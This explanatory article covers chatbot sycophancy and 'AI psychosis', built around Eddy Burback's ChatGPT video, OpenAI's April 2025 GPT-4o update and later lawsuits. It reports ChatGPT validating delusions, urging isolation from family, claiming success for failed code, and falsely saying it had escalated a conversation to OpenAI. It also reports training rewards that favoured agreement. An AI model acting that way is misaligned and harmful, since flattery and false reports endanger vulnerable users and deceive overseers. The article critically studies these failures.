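# Eddy Burback's "ChatGPT made me delusional" and the 2025 debate over chatbot sycophancy and "AI psychosis"

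## ChatGPT's sycophancy problem and the term "AI psychosis"

"ChatGPT made me delusional" is an hour-long video that the American YouTuber Eddy Burback released in autumn 2025. In it, he tells ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that he was the smartest baby of 1996, and then follows its advice.

Burback planned the video as a comedy, according to Boing Boing's *How ChatGPT feeds into and enhances delusion* (2025). By the time it appeared, OpenAI had withdrawn one version of ChatGPT because it flattered users. Psychiatrists were also arguing by then, with the press and among themselves, over what to call it when someone comes to believe things a chatbot made up.

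### How training can reward agreement

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A chatbot can agree with a novelist or praise a good chapter without being sycophantic, but it is sycophantic if it gives a bad chapter the same praise.

The tendency comes at least partly from training. A language model such as GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company then trains the model on good example answers written by people or existing models, and follows this with reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to make higher-scored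 responses more likely. One signal may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

This feedback loop can produce flattery without anyone asking for it. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan and the model writes two replies, one that lists the flaws and one that praises the vision. If raters pick the praise slightly more often, it gets a slightly higher score, and over many comparisons the model learns to praise weak plans.

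There is decent evidence that raters favor responses that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all five. It also examined existing records of which responses people had preferred, and found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models (programs that learn to predict human ratings and stand in for raters during training) sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

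Later work complicates this account. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it was often unclear whether the fault lay in the learned score, in the procedure that optimizes the model against it, or in both (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human ratings and found the preferred responses only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the widest margins in favor of validation often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Human ratings therefore push models towards flattery in some conversations and not in others, depending on the subject, whether the user's claim is true, how open the user is to correction and how the ratings were gathered. The effect on a finished chatbot also depends on what else the developer rewards, and OpenAI changed its mix of rewards in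 April 2025.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

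Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor the more agreeable reply. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It wrote that each change "may have played a part", so the thumbs data probably contributed but is not proven to be the only cause.

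Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation fits how thumbs-up ratings work, since they record a user's immediate reaction to a reply but not how acting on it affects them a month later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

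OpenAI released the update mostly because its test results were good. The offline evaluations, which run a new model through prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally showed nothing alarming. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. In the A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions, people seemed to like it. No test at the deployment stage tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

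The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to win users' approval will score well on such measures.

OpenAI's human testers talk to each new model in sessions that the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive results, chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

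Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated copy of a November 2025 New York Times investigation, reports that the winning candidate was called HH internally and that, according to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the same investigation, adds that the Model Behavior team, responsible for the chatbot's tone, found HH too sycophantic and that management approved it anyway. If that is right, OpenAI had identified the specific problem before the launch.

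By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages, to reduce the worst of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which remained ChatGPT's default model that summer, so the withdrawn update can't explain sycophantic replies the model gave months later. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also conceded that its safety work had not made a primary focus of people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before.

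### What "AI psychosis" means

Unearned praise for a business plan may cost someone money, but a chatbot's agreement may worsen delusions in a person who is beginning to lose touch with reality. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in an August 2023 editorial that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. At the time, he had little evidence beyond his own experiments with ChatGPT and what Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as calling a gut feeling. His later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, describes the mechanism he suspects. A person prone to psychosis mentions a slightly unusual or false belief, and the chatbot supports it. Each time this happens, the person's thinking can move further from reality.

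Østergaard also opened a new ChatGPT account and wrote as if he were experiencing at least hypomania, a milder form of mania. The chatbot encouraged his elated mood, helped him draft a flirtatious message to a waitress and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency that would follow the planets. He acknowledged that this was a single conversation, held to prove a point, and that he may have led the chatbot on.

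McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* traces the first reports to social media such as Reddit, before journalists picked them up. In May 2025, Rolling Stone wrote about Reddit users whose partners and relatives had come to believe they were on sacred missions. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* relayed the story using the phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis". "AI psychosis" became the popular label for delusions that begin or deepen during heavy chatbot use, though it is not a diagnosis.

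Many clinicians dislike the term "AI psychosis", and one complaint is that "psychosis" is too broad. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, explains in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that the word covers four main kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there), disorganized behavior and disorganized speech. The standard American diagnostic manual, quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, defines delusions as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The reported chatbot cases feature delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, therefore told WIRED in September 2025 that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name. His remark is recorded in *AI psychosis, AI delusional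 disorder*, a post on a linguistics mailing list.

The word "fixed" is central to the definition of a delusion. Girgis rates conviction in a belief from 1 to 100 percent and calls the belief a delusion only at the very top. Below that, a person still has some doubt, which a friend or doctor can work with. He says a chatbot usually strengthens a strange idea the person already has, perhaps raising conviction from 20 percent to 30. The worst case is the last step from 99 to 100, which he regards as irreversible. The scale does not apply to someone who knowingly recites a false belief for a camera.

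The "AI" half of the label draws objections too, because it implies a cause that nobody has established. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, read the news stories and expected a wave of patients. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) reports that the wave never came. He thinks the press applies the term whenever a chatbot is involved at all, and with two co-authors he has proposed sorting cases by the part the chatbot plays:

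- As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them.
- As an amplifier, it worsens an illness that is already there, for example by keeping a patient awake all night with an invented romance.
- As a co-author, it helps develop a story that pushes the user towards risky acts.
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about, as when someone decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

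Only the catalyst would be AI psychosis in the full sense, and Torous considers it very rare. The distinction matters in practice because if a man who is developing schizophrenia fixates on a chatbot, taking it away will probably not stop the schizophrenia. Other clinicians report seeing more cases than Torous has. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told WIRED that he had counted a dozen severe enough to need hospital treatment. The two accounts are compatible if most of Sakata's patients were already vulnerable.

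Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", meaning persistent false beliefs that a person develops with a chatbot over sustained use. The term leaves open whether chatbots cause the delusions, and they think that question should stay open for now. Patients had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, and it is not yet clear whether chatbots introduce a new mechanism or intensify an existing one. The obvious difference is that chatbots reply to the user. Østergaard is personally "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it.

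### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

By then, OpenAI had conceded part of the problem, writing in a post that there had been instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Days later, on 7 August 2025, the company made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented the new model as less effusively agreeable. OpenAI had trained it not to over-agree, using examples that would normally lead to over-agreement. On prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on prompts it chose, and gave no rate for ordinary conversation. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, the measure on which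 the bad April update had done well.

Many users were dissatisfied, mainly because GPT-4o was gone. OpenAI had removed it and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period, and old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Some people had depended on GPT-4o for work, while others felt its loss personally. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

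OpenAI quickly backed down. On 8 August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. VentureBeat reported that they had it again within 24 hours, while Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* says it returned over the weekend, behind a setting for older models. By 12 August, it was back in the main menu for all paying users. In one post, Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and acknowledged that ChatGPT could reinforce delusion in a small percentage of users.

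For the rest of the summer and into the autumn, paying customers could choose between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. This choice comes up in Burback's video. Miller (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Plays Along With YouTuber’s Delusions, Things Turn Dark Fast* that GPT-5 suggested psychological services, but that users could switch back to GPT-4o.

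## What Burback did in the video and what it can show

Burback is a comedian who makes commentary videos for YouTube and sometimes performs elaborate stunts for them. VidCon's *Eddy Burback*, a profile from the online video convention, says he visited and reviewed every Rainforest Cafe in North America. His channel had 2.11 million subscribers in June 2025, according to vidIQ's *Eddy Burback YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), and his videos averaged about 35 minutes. The ChatGPT video runs about an hour. It was online by 3 November 2025, when Boing Boing recommended it.

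### The experiment

Burback began by telling ChatGPT that he had been the smartest baby in the world in 1996. In Miller's account, he claimed that he could produce masterpieces and solve complex equations before his first birthday. He expected ChatGPT to push back, but it agreed enthusiastically within two messages. In a commentary on sycophancy for The Real News Network, Janis, Graham and Scherker also say that ChatGPT agreed within a few short prompts.

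ChatGPT then led Burback through a series of absurd steps to recover the genius he had supposedly lost by growing up. Minnis's student-journal essay *AI* (2026) also describes a chase, in which Burback moved from place to place to escape people who wanted his "baby genius".

When Burback suggested that his family and friends did not understand his genius, ChatGPT encouraged him to cut off contact with them and to stop sharing his location with his twin brother. Walker (2025), in a blog note also titled *ChatGPT made me delusional*, thought the chatbot was ready at any moment to blame the people closest to Burback. He also noticed that ChatGPT kept the story going by repeatedly saying things that could be true but almost certainly were not. The advice about family is probably the most dangerous in the video, because relatives and friends are well placed to notice when someone is losing touch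 with reality.

ChatGPT also told Burback to leave for the desert. According to Boing Boing, it advised him to move to an RV in the middle of nowhere and tap into radio towers to amplify his brainwaves. It told him to eat baby food and pray to a rock. *LLMs, Creativity, and Experience*, Ward's newsletter essay critical of AI, adds that ChatGPT told Burback to buy several baseball hats, and says that all this happened within a few days of the start. Burback ate the baby food on camera, pretended to worship desert rocks and put up tinfoil.

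GPT-5 interrupted the story when it arrived and suggested psychological services, though users could switch back to GPT-4o. It isn't clear how far into the journey this happened. The interruption helps date the conversation to around August 2025, months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering April update. Burback was therefore probably following the ordinary GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version, when he went to the desert.

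Accounts of the video differ on who came up with the baby idea. Boing Boing, Miller and Minnis say Burback made the claim and ChatGPT accepted it, whereas Ward writes that ChatGPT led him to the idea. Ward may mean the plan to prove his genius scientifically, which ChatGPT could have suggested after he made the boast. The difference matters because it is worse for a chatbot to introduce a false belief than to go along with one the user already holds. By most accounts, ChatGPT only went along with the opening claim, though it clearly invented much of what followed.

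Accounts of the tinfoil also differ. Ward places it in a hotel room, Minnis describes it covering the bedroom, bed and electronics in Burback's own apartment, and Janis and colleagues say that he wrapped himself in it. He may have done all three.

Miller writes that ChatGPT never questioned the story or suggested that Burback might need help, but also reports in the same article that GPT-5 suggested psychological services. The first statement most likely refers only to GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o raised no objection in the parts of the conversation that Burback chose to show.

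### Burback's conclusions and the reception

Reviewers describe Burback's aims more fully than his conclusions. Boing Boing says that he set out to create a delusion in order to understand how it happens. Cornell College's *Her* (2026), a student essay about the Spike Jonze film, says that he wanted to see how easy it would be to go into "AI psychosis". He knew that the story was false, but Boing Boing reports that making the video still affected him deeply, and largely unintentionally. ChatGPT's voice mode may have contributed, since Miller found that its realistic inflections made the exchange feel disturbingly authentic. None of these accounts mentions Burback proposing a remedy.

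The reviewers draw broader lessons of their own. Miller calls ChatGPT's agreeableness a dangerous design flaw and says that only minimal guardrails protect someone who is genuinely struggling. Janis and colleagues worry about sycophantic AI in schools and the military. The Cornell College essay concludes that it takes very little to make a chatbot call any idea, however implausible, the smartest ever, but one conversation can't establish a claim that broad.

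Most of these reviewers admired the video. Boing Boing called it "one of the most harrowing looks" at the danger language models pose to the mind, and "absolutely essential" viewing. Janis and colleagues found it equally hilarious and profoundly disturbing, although the written introduction to their commentary misidentifies ChatGPT's maker. Walker praised the editing but admitted that he had mostly listened without watching.

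Ward also recommends the video as a darkly funny account of how fast a chatbot conversation can go wrong, but calls the title clickbait because "the video was a knowing experiment". The criticism is fair, since Burback never believed the story.

### Whether ChatGPT was playing along

An obvious objection to the experiment is that ChatGPT was playing along with a joke. Burback's claim to have been the smartest baby of 1996 sounds like the start of a comedy sketch, and he meant it as one. People use chatbots for games and fiction, and many would find it tiresome if a chatbot suggested therapy in response to every tall story. If Burback had asked ChatGPT to improvise a scene with him, its agreement would not have been sycophantic.

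The reply to this objection is that a sincere user could type the same words. ChatGPT had only the conversation to go on, with no information that Burback would later edit it into a video, so someone who really believed in a lost genius and sent the same messages would have received the same kinds of answer. Michigan Public (2026) describes one sincere user, Allan Brooks, who contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada about cybersecurity threats that ChatGPT claimed he had discovered.

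The reply is stronger for some parts of the conversation than for others. Agreeing that a man was a brilliant baby is harmless if he is joking, and may do only a little harm if he is not. Advising him to stop sharing his location with his brother asks him to change something in his life, which a scene partner doesn't need to do to keep a story going. As ChatGPT moved from claims about 1996 to advice about Burback's present family and whereabouts, the potential harm from mistaking a sincere user for a joker grew, and playing along became harder to excuse.

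ChatGPT could have asked Burback whether he meant it. He would presumably have stayed in character and said yes, so the question might not have changed the video much. But it would have given a user who still had some doubt a chance to express it.

But a sincere user might not type the same words. Burback wanted the story to continue, so he had a reason to accept each new instruction and little reason to test any of them. Brooks eventually checked ChatGPT's claims with Google's Gemini chatbot, which in the end told him they weren't possible. The video therefore shows how ChatGPT treated an unusually cooperative believer. To learn how chatbots treat less cooperative ones, researchers need the transcripts of real users. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced such users'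 beliefs.

### GPT-5 as a control

Burback does not seem to have planned any comparison. A researcher might have told the same story to several chatbots, or had a second user tell ChatGPT something eccentric but harmless. The closest thing to a control in the video is the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which OpenAI made for its own reasons. Burback and his story stayed the same, but GPT-5 suggested psychological services, which GPT-4o apparently had not done.

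This is some evidence that the model made a difference, and it fits OpenAI's claim to have trained GPT-5 to agree less readily. It also weakens the objection that ChatGPT was only playing along with a joke. If GPT-5 could find reasons for concern in what Burback had written, the conversation was not so obviously a joke that any chatbot would have treated it as one.

Still, it is a weak control, mainly because the switch to GPT-5 came partway through the story. By then, Burback may have told ChatGPT about the desert, the pursuers and the baby food, all of which sound more worrying than his opening boast about infancy. GPT-4o might also have suggested help if someone had shown it the whole story at once, and GPT-5 might have accepted the opening boast. If GPT-4o went straight back to encouraging Burback once he restored it, timing becomes a less likely explanation, but that would still be only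 one switch in each direction. A proper test would give both models the same messages from the beginning, many times.

Burback also didn't test GPT-5 for long. A model that recommends a psychologist on the first day might go along with the story by the fifth, after the user has dismissed the suggestion several times. The video can't rule this out if Burback switched back to GPT-4o soon after the suggestion. He had good reason to switch, since a chatbot that kept recommending professional help would have ended the plot.

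Even if GPT-5 was more careful, the comparison can't show why, because the two models differ in many ways besides their training on agreement. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a "unified system" that chooses between answering quickly and thinking for longer, so the better reply could have come from extra reasoning, the training against sycophancy or some other change. According to Minnis, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

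### What one edited conversation can show

The video does show that people could get such responses from ChatGPT, including advice to a man with grandiose beliefs to leave his family. One genuine example is enough to establish this, without a control or a typical user. OpenAI did not claim otherwise, and had admitted in August that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion. Burback showed in detail what such a failure could look like, and how far it could go if the user did as ChatGPT suggested.

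Viewers can't tell from the video how often ChatGPT responded this way, because Burback cut a conversation that lasted days down to about an hour. They don't know how many replies he left out, how often he rephrased a question or whether he started again after a dull beginning. Even an honest editor would tend to keep the strangest replies, since they are the funniest and the most alarming.

Asking repeatedly can also make rare replies look common. Suppose each ChatGPT reply independently had a 10 percent chance of containing a certain piece of bad advice. A user who asked 20 times would have about an 88 percent chance of getting the advice at least once, and could then show only that reply. None of the reviewers suggests that Burback did this, but the finished video would look much the same if he had.

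The speed of ChatGPT's first agreement is better evidence of how often it accepted claims like Burback's than the bizarre advice it gave later. If GPT-4o had usually rejected such claims, it would have been unlikely to agree within two messages. It therefore probably accepted them quite readily, provided that the video shows his first attempt. The reviewers' agreement about the speed adds little because they all watched the same recording.

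The later advice is harder to generalize from. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and after a few days that conversation included ChatGPT agreeing that Burback was a genius and Burback following its instructions. Most people would have stopped long before the tinfoil, so few conversations would have reached that point even if GPT-4o would have led any user there. Estimating how often a chatbot gives such advice requires many conversations, chosen in advance and judged by the same rules, which is why researchers run tests with simulated users.

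The video is weakest as evidence about illness. A delusional spiral depends on the user as well as the chatbot, and Burback was playing a part. He had no delusion for ChatGPT to strengthen, and nobody reports that he developed one. His distress seems to have been real, but a disturbing project can upset a healthy person without making him psychotic.

A psychiatrist assessing a real patient would ask, for example, whether the belief came before the chatbot, how the patient had been sleeping and whether the belief continued after the conversations stopped. A performance cannot provide this history. Without it, even a sincere user's transcript would not show whether the chatbot had started the illness or worsened an existing one.

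## People who believed the chatbot, and the lawsuits that followed

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported his case in The New York Times that August, in an article DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks gave them his entire chat history. He had written 90,000 words to ChatGPT over 21 days and about 300 hours, and it had replied with more than a million.

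It began on 6 May, after Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorizing 300 digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms, and the conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When he remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers that reply the point at which ChatGPT, until then fairly straightforward and accurate, began to flatter him.

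ChatGPT soon told Brooks that a vague idea of his about numbers and time was revolutionary. Brooks hadn't finished high school and was skeptical. At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

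Brooks also wanted proof. ChatGPT, which he had named Lawrence, wrote real computer programs to test the theory on the encryption that protects payments and private messages. When the programs made little progress, it reported success anyway. A method for breaking encryption would endanger computer systems everywhere, so ChatGPT told him to warn people. He sent messages it had drafted to security professionals and government agencies, and only one person replied. The lack of interest from experts was good evidence against the theory, but ChatGPT told Brooks that the silence showed how serious the findings were and that a national security agency was probably watching him.

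By then Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual, and his work was suffering. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to Google's Gemini, which he used for his job. Gemini responded that the chance it was real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which responded after a long exchange that the story was false.

Gemini had the advantage of seeing the whole story at once. Hill and Freedman tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation, each under 20 messages long, and asking for the next reply. Both chatbots responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation the excerpt came from. So the problem wasn't limited to GPT-4o, and false claims already in a conversation seem to make further ones more likely. The test doesn't show whether Claude or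 Gemini would have made the same claims if they had started from the question about pi.

Nor can the withdrawn April update explain the case, since OpenAI had finished rolling it back about a week before Brooks asked his question.

Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She thought his cannabis use was significant, which Brooks disputes. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan worked from a transcript, and the therapist met Brooks only after he had given up the belief. He gave it up when he got a clear answer from outside the conversation, whereas a delusion in the strict sense would have persisted.

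### Steven Adler's reading of the transcript

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had worked at the company for four years, studied the full conversation and published an analysis in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that, after Brooks realized the truth, ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" and later that it had submitted several critical flags. Both claims were false. Adler knew how these systems worked, but ChatGPT was so insistent that he asked OpenAI whether it had gained the ability to escalate conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

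A distressed user who believes the company is already looking into his case has less reason to seek help elsewhere. Brooks also repeatedly wrote to OpenAI himself. Adler found the replies largely generic, with advice on personalization settings, although one support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

Adler also tried to measure the flattery with classifiers, programs that label text automatically. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built these to study users' emotional well-being and had released them publicly. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. The sample is small for a conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges. It also lacks a baseline, since ChatGPT presumably agrees with most users in ordinary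 conversations. Adler's practical point is stronger, that OpenAI had tools that could spot the problem and had not connected them to anything that would interrupt the conversation.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

### Eugene Torres and "Ms. A"

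Hill had already reported on Eugene Torres in June 2025. Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, became convinced after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he was living in a simulation. Longreads (2025) quotes ChatGPT telling him about the world: "It was built to contain you. But it failed. You’re waking up." Like Brooks, he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, which describes him without naming him, adds that ChatGPT assured him that an act that would have killed him would not harm him if he believed strongly enough. He stopped believing he was in a simulation after he asked further questions.

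The best-documented medical case is a 26-year-old woman whom her doctors call Ms. A. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on both her medical history and her chat logs. She worked in medicine and understood how language models operate. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been psychotic or manic.

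After a shift that left her 36 hours short of sleep, Ms. A began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night pressing it to "unlock" information about him. ChatGPT at first warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and as her conviction grew it wrote, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

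Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she relapsed and spent three more days in hospital. She had continued to use ChatGPT heavily, but it was now running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

Stimulants and lost sleep can each contribute to psychosis, and Ms. A also described a long-standing tendency towards magical thinking. Both times, she was taking the stimulant, sleeping poorly and using the chatbot, and in hospital her doctors changed several things at once. Her relapse while using GPT-5 also counts against blaming GPT-4o alone. Pierre and colleagues call it new-onset psychosis "in the setting of" chatbot use, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

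### How Brooks's case compares with the video

Both Brooks and Burback heard from ChatGPT that they were geniuses, and both acted on it.

| | Burback | Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Knew the story was false | Believed it, with recurring doubts |
| Duration | Several days or more, cut to an hour of video | About 300 hours over 21 days |
| Source of the false idea | Burback made the first claim, and ChatGPT added much of the rest | Brooks offered vague ideas, and ChatGPT declared them a discovery |
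| Requests for a check | None that reviewers mention | More than 50 to ChatGPT, then one to Gemini |
| Isolation | ChatGPT advised him to cut off family and friends | He told his best friend to keep quiet after ChatGPT warned of surveillance |
| Harm | Distress from making the video | Lost sleep, missed meals, neglected work and lasting fear of mental illness |

Brooks's requests for a reality check matter most here. Burback had little reason to ask ChatGPT whether its claims were true, but Brooks had real doubts and voiced them dozens of times, and ChatGPT talked him out of them. In this respect the video probably makes the problem look milder than it can be, because viewers may assume that they would have avoided it by asking whether any of it was true.

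ChatGPT also bears more responsibility for what Brooks came to believe. Burback started with an absurd boast, while Brooks started with a sensible question and a loose remark about physics. ChatGPT presented the remark as a breakthrough and then invented test results to support it.

ChatGPT's advice about isolation was worse in the video. Brooks kept in touch with his friends, but this helped him less than one might expect, because his best friend, Louis, told him that he might be onto something, and other friends were drawn in too. Friends can only correct a false belief if they recognize it as false, which is easier with Burback's baby food and tinfoil than with Brooks's cryptography.

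### The first lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Theirs was the first of the California suits against the company over psychological harm from ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT unsafely and failed to warn users of the danger. Their main claims are negligence and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They also claim wrongful death and unfair business practices.

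*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025 by blaming Adam's misuse of the platform. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company cited its terms of use, which bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from civil claims over content that other people provide. Particle News adds that OpenAI pointed to more than 100 crisis prompts in the chats and to risk factors that predated the chats. The family's lawyers called the response disturbing and cited chats in which, they say, GPT-4o discouraged Adam from seeking help.

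Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, one of them from Brooks. Four concern people who died by suicide, including a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their petition to have the cases handled together, available with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features they consider defective:

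- a memory that stores intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- a tendency to prolong conversations
- round-the-clock availability, which can displace human relationships

The legal theories are much the same as in the Raines' suit, except that Brooks has no wrongful death claim. The lawyers expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in every case, but those defenses would fit some cases better than others. Brooks was an adult asking about mathematics, so OpenAI would find it hard to accuse him of misuse. It would have a better chance of disputing what caused his breakdown, and Vasan's comments about cannabis would help.

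The petition attributes all eight plaintiffs' injuries to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". It includes Adam Raine among them, although press accounts of his suit concern conversations about suicide. The lawyers who wrote the petition no longer represented the Raines. In Brooks's case, the phrase conflicts with his therapist's opinion.

As part of its defense, OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This matters because strict liability traditionally applies to products. In a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a federal court in Florida rejected a similar argument at an early stage because the claims targeted specific design features. The court was also not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected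 by the First Amendment. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but the plaintiffs there can cite it as a precedent.

Plaintiffs also face the difficulty that no programmer wrote the harmful sentences. Those who allege a design defect may have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is hard when even developers can't say exactly why a model produced particular words. The plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to agree less readily within months of Brooks's ordeal.

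### Later suits and the position in December 2026

On 29 December 2025, lawyers for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, sued OpenAI in federal court. They allege that ChatGPT's design fed his delusions and that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks. A separate state case concerns his mother's death. The Daily Journal (2026) lists strict liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death among the claims in both cases. OpenAI argued that the federal case overlapped too much with the state case to go ahead. *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (Courthouse News) reports that a judge rejected that argument in April 2026, ruling only on whether the two cases could run at the same time.

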